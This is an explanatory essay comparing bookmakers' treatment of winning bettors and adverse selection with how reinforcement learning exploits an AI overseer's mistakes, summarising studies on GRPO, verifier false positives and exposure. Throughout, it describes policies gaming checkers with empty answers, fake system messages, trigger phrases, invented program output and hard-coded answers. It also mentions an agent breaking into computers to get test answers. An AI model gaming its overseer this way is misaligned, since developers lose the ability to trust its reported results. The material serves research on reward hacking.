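A restricted bettor can still see the odds, and people they know may still be able to bet at them. One customer complained in Racing Post's *Betting account restrictions on the rise* that a firm would not take his bet on a golfer at 10–1 but would take it from his wife or son. In the newspaper's survey of almost 10,000 bettors, 31.9% reported a restriction in the previous 12 months, up from 25.6% in 2023. This is far above the Commission's 4.31%, but the survey counts people rather than accounts, and one person may have accounts at several firms. Keen bettors are also probably more likely to answer the survey.

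According to Rhodes, the Commission worries that customers may respond by moving to illegal bookmakers or betting through several accounts. Using several accounts undermines the checks that firms use to prevent crime and protect consumers, and bookmakers try to detect it. In its house rules, included in the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Meeting Packet* (2024), Fanatics reserves the right to apply a single maximum payout to customers who act as a group to get around the limit. Legal Sports Report found that some of the company's 2026 notices refer to "a network of restricted users that signal potential arbitrage positions". A rule based on association can catch a skilled bettor's new account, but also an innocent friend's.

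Multiple accounts let a bettor evade the limit and also hide whose opinion a bet expresses. In the earlier example, a bet from a known skilled customer led the bookmaker to multiply its odds by 9. If the same person bets through a cousin's new account, the bookmaker sees an ordinary customer and multiplies them by 1.04. It still holds the losing bet but has learned almost nothing from it. A firm that leaves the original account open with a small limit may still see the customer's opinions under the right name.

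Firms that exclude skilled bettors can often get the same information elsewhere. Bookmakers known as "sharp" accept these customers and use their bets to correct the odds, which competitors can then see. The average odds that Kaunitz and colleagues used predicted results very well and were available to bookmakers as well as bettors. Strumpf found that illegal bookmakers in New York kept almost exactly to the odds in Nevada's legal market. A firm therefore loses little information by excluding its best-informed customers, as long as other firms accept them. If every firm excluded them, there would be no corrected odds to copy. An AI developer who screens out the outputs that exploit an overseer may have no such outside source for the information those outputs contain.

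The law could require bookmakers to take bets from winning customers. Australia has a minimum-bet rule that ensures customers can bet to win a specified amount, according to Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures*. Britain has no such rule, and Rhodes says that firms may restrict successful bettors as a commercial decision. In Massachusetts, a consultant recommended bringing in more places that would take winning bettors' bets. He considered prediction markets, betting exchanges and sharp bookmakers the best answer to limits, according to Dorson (2025) in *Some Massachusetts Bettors Are Being Limited*.

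An exchange can welcome winners because its customers bet against each other and it takes only a commission. Levitt mentions one that charged less than 1% of each bet. He also points out that horse and dog racing, where owners and trainers have much inside information, usually relies on pool betting. In pool betting, the operator takes a fixed share of all the stakes and the winning customers divide the rest. Insiders can still profit from what they know, but at the other bettors' expense rather than the operator's.

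## Why does optimization select an overseer's mistakes, and is that adverse selection?

Training changes which outputs an overseer has to judge. This can have much the same effect as customers choosing to bet only where the overseer is wrong, even though an overseer has no such customers. Suppose a policy produces three kinds of output and the overseer accepts each kind at a fixed rate.

| Kind of output | Share at the start | Overseer accepts | Share after training |
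|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 95% | 15% |
| Ordinary error | 69% | 5% | 35% |
| Exploit | 1% | 90% | 50% |

At the start, 700 of every 1,000 outputs are bad. The overseer accepts an average of 34.5 ordinary errors and 9 exploits, so its false-positive rate is 43.5/700, or 6.2%. Now suppose training makes the exploit half of all outputs, while the ratio of correct outputs to ordinary errors stays the same. About 848 of every 1,000 outputs are now bad, and the overseer accepts 467 of them. Its false-positive rate has risen to 55%, even though it accepts each kind of output at the same rate as before.

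The acceptance rate rises from 33% to 61%, while the share of correct outputs halves, from 30% to 15%. The chance that an accepted output is correct falls from 87% to 24%. A developer who watched only the acceptance rate would think the policy was improving. Glosten and Milgrom's dealer accounts for this kind of change by estimating what an asset is worth given that somebody wants to buy it. The overseer makes no such adjustment and judges each output the same way whatever mix it receives.

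A starting rate of 6.2% is optimistic for a real checker. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured how many wrong answers three types of checker caught. Public tests for code caught 82–91%, but a language model checking answers to Olympiad problems caught only 9–13%, so it accepted about nine wrong answers in ten.

The example assumes that the exploit grows at the expense of correct outputs, but the reason isn't obvious. The overseer accepts correct outputs slightly more often than the exploit, so rewarding whatever it accepts should favour correct outputs. The explanation depends partly on whether the overseer gives numerical scores or yes/no verdicts.

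### Selecting on a noisy score

Suppose an output's score is its true value plus an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a variance of 2, and the average error of an output with a given score is

E[error | score] = Cov(error, score)/Var(score) × score = score/2

Half of whatever an output scores above the average is therefore error. This is true of every output, but it matters most for those with extreme scores, which are the ones optimization selects.

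In best-of-1,000 sampling with normally distributed scores, the winning score is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of the score is √2, so the winning score averages 4.58, of which 2.29 is value and 2.29 is error. Selection by a perfect overseer would have produced an output worth 3.24 on average.

Economists know this effect from auctions as the winner's curse. If every bidder makes an unbiased estimate of what an item is worth and bids it, the winner is usually somebody who has overestimated. The optimizer's curse is the same effect when one person estimates the value of many options and picks the highest estimate. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its size:

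average overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here h² is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and κ is the average of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. With the numbers above, the formula gives ½ × 1.41 × 3.24 = 2.29.

Hu and Tang tested language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. Each round produced four new versions, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final version's score on that set was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on fresh questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. More questions helped because much of the error came from the small sample. They would not correct an overseer that accepts empty answers, because it would make the same mistake every time.

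Neither curse by itself makes optimization harmful. In the example with normal errors, taking more draws exaggerates the winner's score more, but it also keeps raising the winner's true value. The result is different if the overseer is much less reliable on a few outputs. Suppose that 1% of outputs have an average value of −3, and that the standard deviation of the overseer's error on them is 5 instead of 1.

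| Outputs drawn | Winning score, equally reliable overseer | True value of that winner | True value if the overseer is unreliable on 1% of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | −0.2 |

A batch of ten will probably contain none of the unreliable outputs, so selection works almost as well as before. A batch of 1,000 contains about ten of them, and one of those ten is selected about half the time. On average, the selected output is slightly worse than one picked at random, even though the overseer is as accurate as before on the other 99%.

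AI safety researchers call this Goodhart's curse. The name combines the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Searching for high scores also turns up options whose scores are too high, and a larger search reaches rarer mistakes. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which a model is accurate and well calibrated on past data, but the option it recommends achieves nothing. There was little past data near that option, so the model's error there barely affected its measured accuracy.

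### When training leaves the odds unchanged

With a yes/no verdict, all accepted outputs get the same reward, and an exploit can't outscore a correct answer. A standard result then predicts that training will not favour exploits over correct answers at all. Suppose the developer maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀. The best possible policy for a given prompt is

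π*(output) ∝ π₀(output) × exp(reward/β)

This multiplies the probability of every accepted output by the same factor, so if a correct answer was 30 times as likely as an accepted exploit before training, it still is afterwards. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes training in this case as a filter that moves probability from rejected outputs to accepted ones without changing the mix of accepted outputs.

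The filter would affect the policy in the first table very differently. This example assumes that every prompt has the same starting mix and that the overseer always gives the same verdict on the same output. As β approaches zero, the policy produces only accepted outputs, of which 87% are correct, 10% are ordinary errors and 3% are exploits. The share of correct outputs has almost tripled, but the false-positive rate is now 100% because the only bad outputs left are those that the overseer accepts. A rising false-positive rate therefore doesn't prove that the policy is getting worse.

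Real training approaches this ideal only roughly. It takes many small steps, often with little or no KL penalty, and each step favours outputs that are already common. If two accepted outputs compete on a single prompt with its own separate parameters, the logarithm of the odds between them changes at a rate of

(π₁ − π₂)(1 − V)

where π₁ and π₂ are their probabilities and V is the share of outputs that the overseer accepts on that prompt. A correct answer with a probability of 30% will pull away from an exploit with 1%. On a hard problem where the correct answer has a probability of 1% and the exploit has 5%, the exploit will pull away instead.

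*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) found a similar dependence on the starting mix in simulations of a simple decision problem. When 10% of accepted outputs were wrong at the start, both reward and correctness improved during training. With 30% wrong, correctness improved for a while and then declined. With 50% wrong, correctness declined throughout, even though reward kept rising.

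### How one prompt's mistake spreads to others

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that makes an exploit more likely on one problem can also make it more likely on others. Li and colleagues show that this can work for or against the exploit. Suppose the policy gives the same wrong answer equally often on every prompt, the verifier accepts that answer on a share u of prompts, and the policy's overall acceptance rate is V. Where the verifier accepts the wrong answer, its reward is 1 − V above average. Where the verifier rejects it, its reward is V below average. The average push is

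u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

Training therefore makes a wrong answer more common if the verifier accepts it on a larger share of prompts than V, the policy's current acceptance rate. If V is 50%, an answer accepted on a quarter of prompts has an average push of −0.25, and one accepted on every prompt has +0.5. V rises as the policy improves, so training can favour an answer early on and later make it less common. In Li and colleagues' fuller version, each prompt's weight depends on how often the policy gives the wrong answer there and how strongly an update on that prompt affects the others.

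The false-positive rate does not appear in this formula, and Li and colleagues designed an experiment that held it fixed. Their policy, a small neural network with about 100,000 parameters, had to multiply two single-digit numbers. There were only 64 problems and 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the probability of every answer exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer, which is a false-positive rate of 1 in 99 if every wrong answer counts equally. They varied only how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer.

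Before the main training, they taught the policy to give these wrong answers occasionally. It was right 44% of the time, and on the average problem about 12.8% of its accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, training reduced that share to 2.5% and raised accuracy to 97.4%. When all 64 problems had the same accepted wrong answer, the share was 16.0% and accuracy was 84.0%. The rise above 12.8% is weak evidence, because the ten runs ended anywhere between 2% and 56%, and half ended below the starting level.

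That comparison used a small step size. Larger steps and other training methods gave a much clearer result. The table shows the average change in the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| Training method | A different wrong answer for each problem | The same wrong answer for all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam (a common optimizer), cautious steps | −10.4 points | +2.8 points |
| Adam, steps three times as large | −9.8 points | +60.0 points |
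| GRPO with groups of eight | −10.3 points | +66.3 points |

To check that shared parameters were responsible, the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network. The number of problems with the same wrong answer then made almost no difference, and accuracy was 95.9% even when all 64 had the same one. In a separate experiment, they varied both the number of problems sharing a wrong answer and the false-positive rate. The first explained 43% of the variation in how far training shifted the odds between wrong and right answers, and the second explained 12%.

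A further test separated the effect of the policy's initial behavior from that of the verifier's mistakes. The policy started out giving one particular wrong answer about equally often on every problem, and only the verifier varied. Training suppressed that answer even when the verifier accepted it on half of the problems, and failed to suppress it only when the verifier accepted it on all of them. This fits the formula, since V approaches 1 as the policy learns to satisfy the verifier.

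The same reasoning could explain the exploit's growth in the first table. The overseer accepts the exploit 90% of the time and accepts 33% of all outputs, so the exploit's average push is +0.57. Correct outputs have a slightly larger push of +0.62, but the correct answer to one problem is usually wrong for the next. In Li and colleagues' experiment, updates favouring the universal wrong answer pointed in partly the same direction on different problems, with an average cosine similarity of 0.29, compared with 0.03 for correct answers.

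Results may differ for a large language model, because skill at one mathematics problem helps with others. Updates in favour of correct answers therefore probably reinforce each other more than they did in a two-layer network trained on 64 multiplication problems. Li and colleagues also note that their formula covers only one of several effects of sharing parameters, and that the others are about as large. The experiment is strong evidence that two verifiers with the same false-positive rate can have opposite effects, but it only weakly indicates which effect to expect in a commercial system.

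### Is the policy an informed trader?

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of correspondence between models from different fields. The models may be identical apart from their vocabulary, a theorem may translate the solutions of one into solutions of the other, or the models may only have a similar form, so that solutions carry over only under assumptions that often fail. The third kind is a "structural analogy". The comparison between an overseer and a market maker is of this kind, and it could fail in four places.

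The first is that a policy may know nothing about the overseer. But selection can produce the same pattern of bets as inside knowledge. Suppose a bookmaker has 1,000 customers who each follow a different arbitrary rule and spread all their money over many bets in every round. One rule happens to pick out mispriced odds and gains 20% a round, while the others lose 5%. If everyone starts with the same amount, the customer with that rule has about a quarter of all the money after 25 rounds and 99% after 50. The bookmaker now loses money on the same bets an expert would have placed.

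Training works in a similar way, so the "knowledge" of the overseer's weakness may exist only in the history of updates. The policy may have acquired a habit that happens to score well, so a monitor that reads its reasoning for signs of an intention to cheat may find none. A more capable policy could also work out what the overseer is likely to accept, and would then be much closer to an informed trader in the ordinary sense.

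A second difference is that when an overseer rewards an exploit, the same exploit becomes more likely in the next batch. This is how 1% could become 50% in the first table. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, the share of informed traders stays fixed even when they profit. The developer has a compensating advantage, since it can stop training or restore an earlier version of the policy, whereas a bookmaker can't undo a bettor's skill.

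The policy also lacks the restraint of Kyle's insider, who limits her order because she knows it will move the price. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses training in which the developer periodically retrains the reward model on the policy's own outputs. Standard methods treat the current reward model as permanent and ignore how the policy's outputs will change it. The policy can then exploit the reward model's blind spots and fill the next round of training data with outputs from them.

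The third difference is that a market maker recovers its losses from noise traders, whereas an overseer has nobody to charge. Profits from correct outputs don't undo what the policy has learned from the bad ones the overseer accepted, though weighing those profits against the losses is a sensible way to decide whether to use the outputs. If an accepted correct output is worth £1 to the developer and an accepted bad one costs £1, then 1,000 outputs bring a profit of about £240 at the start of the first example and a loss of about £320 at the end.

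The dealer's remedy of offering everyone a worse price doesn't work either. An overseer's equivalent would be to reduce the reward for every accepted output from 1 to 0.24, the new chance that an accepted output is correct. Under GRPO this would change nothing, because dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards cancels the reduction. The overseer would have to reduce the reward for exploits in particular, which would require recognizing them.

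### What if the truth never comes out?

The last difference, probably the most serious, is that nobody may ever find out whether an accepted output was good, whereas an asset's value eventually becomes known and a tennis match has a result. Moya and colleagues prove a strong version of this point, assuming that the verifier accepts all correct outputs. Their monitor can see every prompt, output, verdict and parameter during training but has no other information about correctness. It would see the same record whether all the accepted outputs were correct or some were wrong, because the verdicts, and therefore the training, would be the same in both cases.

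In one of their experiments, a small language model had to replace a sequence of digits according to a set of rules, and the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. Earlier fine-tuning had included both correct answers and copied hints. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Anyone who compared a few of these answers with the rules would have noticed the problem. The proof therefore shows only that a developer needs some independent source of information, such as a reference check, to detect exploitation, not that exploitation is undetectable.

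This suggests that the main shortage is information about what the developer wants, which more computing power for the overseer will not supply. A policy can collect as many rewards as the developer has the resources to generate, and it learns from wrong rewards as readily as from right ones. The overseer learns what the developer wants from examples labelled by people or some other reliable source, and it can't produce more of these itself. A developer can train the overseer to look for new exploits, but somebody still has to decide whether an ambiguous output is an exploit. Training the overseer to report its uncertainty runs into the same shortage, because it still has to learn which outputs to be uncertain about.

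A market maker's losses to informed customers at least make its prices more accurate, whereas an overseer that accepts an exploit learns nothing from it unless somebody finds and labels the mistake.

There are two reasons to be less pessimistic. First, checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so an overseer may learn more from a single label than a policy learns from a single reward. Second, many failures occur when the information exists but nobody has given it to the overseer. If an agent breaks into another company's computers to find the answer to a test question, its developers can tell that this is wrong without a better theory of their own values. A language model would probably classify it as wrong too if asked. The agent gets its reward because the verifier checks only the final answer.

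### Moral hazard, gaming and Goodhart's law

Economists might object that a policy in training is a better example of moral hazard than of adverse selection. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) draws the usual distinction that adverse selection arises from hidden information before a deal, and moral hazard from hidden actions afterwards. Moral hazard occurs, for example, when a careful driver becomes reckless once insured.

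By this test, the answer depends on the type of optimization. In best-of-n sampling, the outputs already exist and the overseer only picks one, so the problem is hidden quality. Training changes how the policy behaves, which is closer to hidden action. The second reading has a longer history in AI research. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a faulty reward to a contract that doesn't cover every situation.

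*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts a well-known economic model of employees who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Suppose a policy divides 100 units of effort between the presentation of an answer and its accuracy, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The developer values both equally, but the overseer measures only presentation. If the overseer's score makes up 80% of what the policy optimizes and the developer's real goal makes up 20%, presentation has a total weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 0.2. The policy then spends about 96 units on presentation and 4 on accuracy, for a total quality of 11.8. An even split would have achieved 14.1.

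Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is inevitable whenever an evaluation leaves out something that matters. Their proof shows only that the policy will fall short of the ideal division of effort, not that training will make it worse than it was before. The model also assumes that the overseer measures some qualities exactly and others not at all. The market comparison covers a different case, in which the overseer considers everything relevant but misjudges particular outputs. Moral hazard suggests that a developer should look for what the overseer fails to measure, while adverse selection suggests examining which outputs it has been receiving.

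Another reading comes from research on strategic classification, which studies people who change their characteristics to get a favourable decision from a model, such as loan applicants who open extra accounts to raise their credit scores. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) describes the standard formulation, in which each change has a cost, and cites work by Kleinberg and Raghavan on rules that encourage real improvement instead of gaming. Suppose a loan is worth £1,000 to an applicant, who can get it by gaming the score for £300 or by becoming a better borrower for £800. The applicant will game the score unless the lender makes gaming harder or improvement cheaper. *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the data they later encounter.

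This reading describes the overseer's position well and, unlike a market model, separates gaming from improvement. A policy pays no fee to game the overseer, but training reaches some exploits less easily than others, which has a similar effect. The market comparison is more informative about volume. Each applicant applies for one loan, so the lender's loss from a loophole depends on how many applicants can use it. A policy can direct almost all its outputs to one loophole, as a bettor can stake a large sum on one match.

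The simplest reading is that these are all cases of Goodhart's law. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) divide the law into four types, two of which cover most of the examples so far. In the "regressional" type, selecting for a high score also selects for error, as in the best-of-1,000 example with normal errors. They regard this type as unavoidable for any imperfect measure. In the "extremal" type, optimization reaches unusual cases where the score no longer tracks value, as when the overseer was unreliable on 1% of outputs. In the "causal" type, intervening on the measure or its causes breaks its connection with the goal. The "adversarial" type requires another agent with its own goals, so it applies to a policy only if the policy has goals of its own.

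Goodhart's law is the safest of these descriptions because it assumes the least about the policy. It applies without an informed trader, hidden effort or an applicant with a purpose. For the same reason, it can't be used to predict which mistake will cause the trouble or how quickly. A bookmaker would judge a pricing error by how much money it is likely to attract and how much he would lose on each pound. The equivalent for an overseer is exposure, which for the exploit in the first example is 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.9% at the start and 45% at the end. Lyu and colleagues found that exposure measured before training nearly always identified the first exploit to take hold.

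## Which of an overseer's mistakes does training exploit?

A developer can send a judge empty answers to measure how often it accepts them, but the exposure also depends on how often the policy will produce such answers. Lyu and colleagues measured both rates before training, then recorded which mistakes the policy later exploited.

Lyu and colleagues used 14 kinds of answer that contain no mathematics, such as random characters, a claim of expertise or a fake system message. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had used 13 of these in *From Accuracy to Robustness* to try to fool language models that check answers. Lyu and colleagues sent one example of each kind to seven judges on 471 problems and counted how often the judges accepted them.

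The researchers planted each kind of answer in the fine-tuning data of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, where it made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They prepared three starting policies and gave each kind a different share in each, so that an answer a judge readily accepted was common in one policy and rare in another. They then sampled thousands of outputs from each starting policy to measure how often it produced each kind.

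Each training step used 256 outputs. If 2% of them were of one kind and the judge accepted that kind 60% of the time, the exposure would be 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3.1 false rewards to the policy per step.

### Predicting the first exploit

Lyu and colleagues ran 36 main training runs of 300 steps each, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. Three were controls whose policy had seen no planted examples. They counted a pattern as exploited once accepted wrong answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

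An exploit became established in 12 runs, none of them controls. The table compares how well four scores, all available before training, predicted the outcome.

| Score | Times it picked the first exploit, out of 12 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's false-positive rate for the pattern | 6 | 0.937 |
| How often the policy produces the pattern | 2 | 0.847 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | cannot pick a pattern | 0.379 |

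The AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These figures cover the 24 runs with the four main judges. The false-positive rate does well partly because many of the comparisons are easy. One of the four judges accepted almost none of the patterns, and any score based on acceptance ranks its patterns low. It is harder to predict which of several patterns a judge accepts will be exploited first, and there the false-positive rate was right only half the time. Predicting that less accurate judges would be riskier did worse than guessing, though four judges are too few to establish a trend.

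In five of the 12 runs, the first exploit was neither the pattern the judge accepted most often nor the one the policy produced most often. But the 12 runs started from only three policies, so they are not 12 independent tests.

Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. The policy had collected a few hundred false rewards from each of the first exploits before it took hold, so a pattern that yielded rewards twice as fast should have needed about half as long. The line Lyu and colleagues fitted puts the start of exploitation at about step 140 for two false rewards per step and about step 70 for four. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 per step took hold. Without the planted examples, the policy would have collected fewer than 0.03 false rewards per step from all 14 kinds together, even if the judge had accepted every one.

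### When the two halves disagree

Planted examples made up a quarter of the fine-tuning data, which is a lot, and 14 patterns competed in each run. Lyu and colleagues therefore did six more runs with only two patterns each, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. In each pair, the policy produced one pattern more often and the judge accepted the other more often. The table shows the first of the two runs for each pair.

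| Pair | Pattern | Share of policy's outputs | Judge accepts | False rewards per step | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim of expertise | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes |
| 1 | Assertion of a proof, with no working | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| 2 | Lone punctuation mark | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Yes |
| 2 | Opening phrase with no answer | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | No |
| 3 | Assertion of a proof, with no working | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes |
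| 3 | Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

The pattern with the higher exposure won in all six runs. Auditing the judge alone would have led to the wrong prediction for the first two pairs, and counting the policy's outputs would have led to the wrong one for the third. Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training, which makes this the most convincing part of their evidence. But they trained only on pairs with a clear gap in exposure, and replaced one planned pair because its order was too uncertain, so the result is weak evidence about pairs with similar exposure.

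In three of the six runs, the second pattern later overtook the first exploit, even though its initial exposure had been much lower. This happened because GRPO compares each output with the average of its group. At the start, the second pair's judge accepted about 21% of outputs, so both patterns did much better than average, and the punctuation mark collected more rewards because it was more common. Once nearly every output was a punctuation mark, the average acceptance rate was close to 69%, so another punctuation mark gained almost nothing. The opening phrase, accepted 86% of the time, was still 17 points above average.

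A low starting exposure therefore doesn't guarantee safety later in training. But the later pattern can overtake the earlier one only if the policy still produces it. In one run with the first pair, the assertion disappeared from the policy's outputs before its higher acceptance rate could make it more common, and the claim of expertise remained dominant.

### Why hard problems made exploitation worse

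All 12 main runs in which an exploit took hold used hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. No pattern took hold on easy problems, which the policy had solved five to seven times, even when exposure reached 9.4 false rewards per step. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in the difficulty of the problems. In seven of these pairs, an exploit took hold only on the hard problems, and the reverse never happened.

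The explanation begins with how GRPO scales rewards. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight outputs. The average reward is q, and the standard deviation, calculated with the usual correction for a small sample, is √(8q(1 − q)/7). An accepted output is 1 − q above the average, so its training weight is

Ψ = (1 − q) ÷ √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q))

This is 1.87 at an acceptance rate of 0.2, typical of the hard problems, and 0.69 at a rate of 0.65, typical of the easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore moves the policy about 2.7 times as far on a hard problem as on an easy one.

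Rejected exploits count too, and push the policy the other way. If the judge accepts a pattern at a rate f, the average weight over its accepted and rejected examples is

(f − q) × √(7/(8q(1 − q)))

For a pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time, this average is +0.94 on the hard problems and −0.10 on the easy ones. Training strongly favours the pattern on the hard problems and slightly discourages it on the easy ones, because the policy's ordinary answers do better there. The sign depends on whether f exceeds q, as in Li and colleagues' formula. When Lyu and colleagues multiplied a version of this average by how often the policy produced each pattern, the AUROC rose from 0.974 to 0.993. They note that the hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, which weakens the comparison.

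Hard problems resemble a market with few noise traders, though this comparison is an inference and only half of it holds. When the judge accepts few honest outputs, exploits make up a larger share of what it accepts, just as bad trades make up a larger share of a dealer's business when there are few noise traders. Suppose 4% of outputs are exploits and the judge accepts 60% of them. The accepted exploits are then 12% of all accepted outputs if the judge accepts 20% of all outputs, but under 4% if it accepts 65%.

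Under GRPO, an exploit gains most in the conditions where an informed trader would gain least. Glosten and Milgrom's dealer widens its spread when more of its customers are informed, so each informed trade earns less. In the first version of their model, the profit per informed trade falls from 40 to 25 as the share of informed traders rises from 20% to 50%. Kyle's insider also earns less when there is less noise to hide her orders. GRPO instead gives each accepted output more weight as accepted outputs become scarcer.

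### Random errors and errors a policy can trigger

Lyu and colleagues studied which mistake training would exploit first. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied how much damage the mistake then does. They added errors to a perfect checker. Their policies had to add and subtract a few decimal numbers, so the researchers could always calculate the right answer. Some errors were random, and others depended on something the policy could learn to put in its output. The table gives the policies' true accuracy after 500 steps. Both started at about 20%.

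| Error added to the checker | 1.7-billion-parameter policy | 7-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything with a certain polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything that names a certain programming language | 0.6% | 2.0% |

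Random errors do limited damage because they weaken the training signal without changing its direction. If a checker accepts a fraction *a* of wrong answers and rejects a fraction *b* of right ones, the average reward is 1 − *b* for a right answer and *a* for a wrong one, a difference of 1 − *a* − *b*. If the checker accepts half of wrong answers and rejects no right ones, the difference is 0.5, so a right answer still earns more on average. Because the errors are random, the policy can't learn to raise the average reward for wrong answers.

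The last two rows involve the same kind of error, and a policy can satisfy either checker by including a single word. The results differ because of what else the policies learned to write. The policy that learned to open politely still did the arithmetic, usually correctly, but it stopped improving because the checker now accepted everything it wrote. The policy that learned to name the programming language also wrote something that looked like a program and then made up the program's output, so its accuracy fell from about 20% to almost zero.

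Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with what they call conditional advantage, the average Ψ that a perfect checker would have given the outputs containing a trigger. It is positive when those outputs tend to be better than the others and negative when they tend to be worse. The researchers then trained 51 policies, each against a checker that accepted any output containing a specific three-word phrase.

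Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. One phrase from the instructions appeared in 12.8% of the original policy's outputs and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The trained policy repeated the instructions instead of answering, and its accuracy was 2%. Another phrase had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of outputs. The policy stopped using it and reached 89% accuracy. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually spread, whether common or rare, and accuracy then levelled off, at 68% and 72% in two examples.

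Lyu and colleagues' threshold of 1.92 false rewards per step doesn't carry over to other tasks. The phrase that disappeared was in 5.9% of outputs and guaranteed acceptance, so it would have earned roughly 13 false rewards in Egashira and colleagues' first batch of 256, well above that threshold. It probably still disappeared because the policy could learn the arithmetic quickly, so correct answers soon earned rewards more often than the phrase did. Exposure is therefore better for ranking mistakes within one training run than for deciding whether a run is safe.

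The number of wrong answers an overseer accepts can also be a misleading guide to how much it harms training. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers but produced worse policies, apparently because it taught them to aim too high or too low.

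### Mistakes that training leaves alone

Some mistakes had no effect because the policy never used them. When Egashira and colleagues started from a model already trained to follow instructions, it never named the programming language, and it learned almost as if the checker were perfect. With the base models, when naming the language worked only 80% of the time, learning was much slower but didn't collapse completely. At 50%, the policies no longer exploited this. The reason is probably that, by the formula for average weight, a trick that works half the time does worse than average once the checker accepts more than half of all outputs.

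Policies can also tolerate a lot of random error, up to a point. Besides the earlier case with 40% of rewards flipped, Gupta and Joshi describe work by Plesner and colleagues in which flipping the rewards of up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than two points. Flipping 10% of individual rewards, rather than whole groups, lowered it by 3 to 4.7 points, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when 30% of its rewards were wrong. At 50%, the difference 1 − a − b is zero, so the policy can't learn anything from the rewards.

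The most direct evidence against expecting exploitation everywhere comes from code generation. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to write short programs and rewarded any program that passed the task's original tests, about three per task. A stricter set of about 105 tests per task showed which rewarded programs were false positives. The false positives came from real weaknesses in tests that developers use, and nobody had planted examples of how to exploit them.

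In the main experiment, false positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. On new tasks, the policy was only 0.2 percentage points less accurate than one trained against the stricter tests. Zhang then trained two other models for 800 steps, twice as long, and again found no growth in the share of false positives. The evidence is good for one of these models, but the experiment had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four percentage points in the other.

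Zhang also inspected the false positives and found that only about half were definitely wrong, because the stricter tests sometimes reject acceptable code. But in about an eighth of the groups with any accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive. Training rewarded those mistakes, yet they didn't become more common.

This is probably because the mistakes had little in common. On the task with the most confirmed errors of a persistent kind, all 55 wrong programs were different. A wrong program that passes the tests for one task is also usually useless for the next. This resembles the case in Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment where each problem had its own accepted wrong answer and training made those answers rarer. The mistakes added up to a large exposure, but no single habit could exploit them all. A bookmaker with small errors in hundreds of unrelated markets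 is in a similar position if customers have no simple rule for finding the errors.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a checker with the opposite kind of flaw in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. A model saw descriptions of trains, some travelling east and some west, and had to find the rule that separated them, such as "trains with a red car go east". The checker tested only whether the answer sorted the given trains correctly, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains one by one. The same trick worked on every problem.

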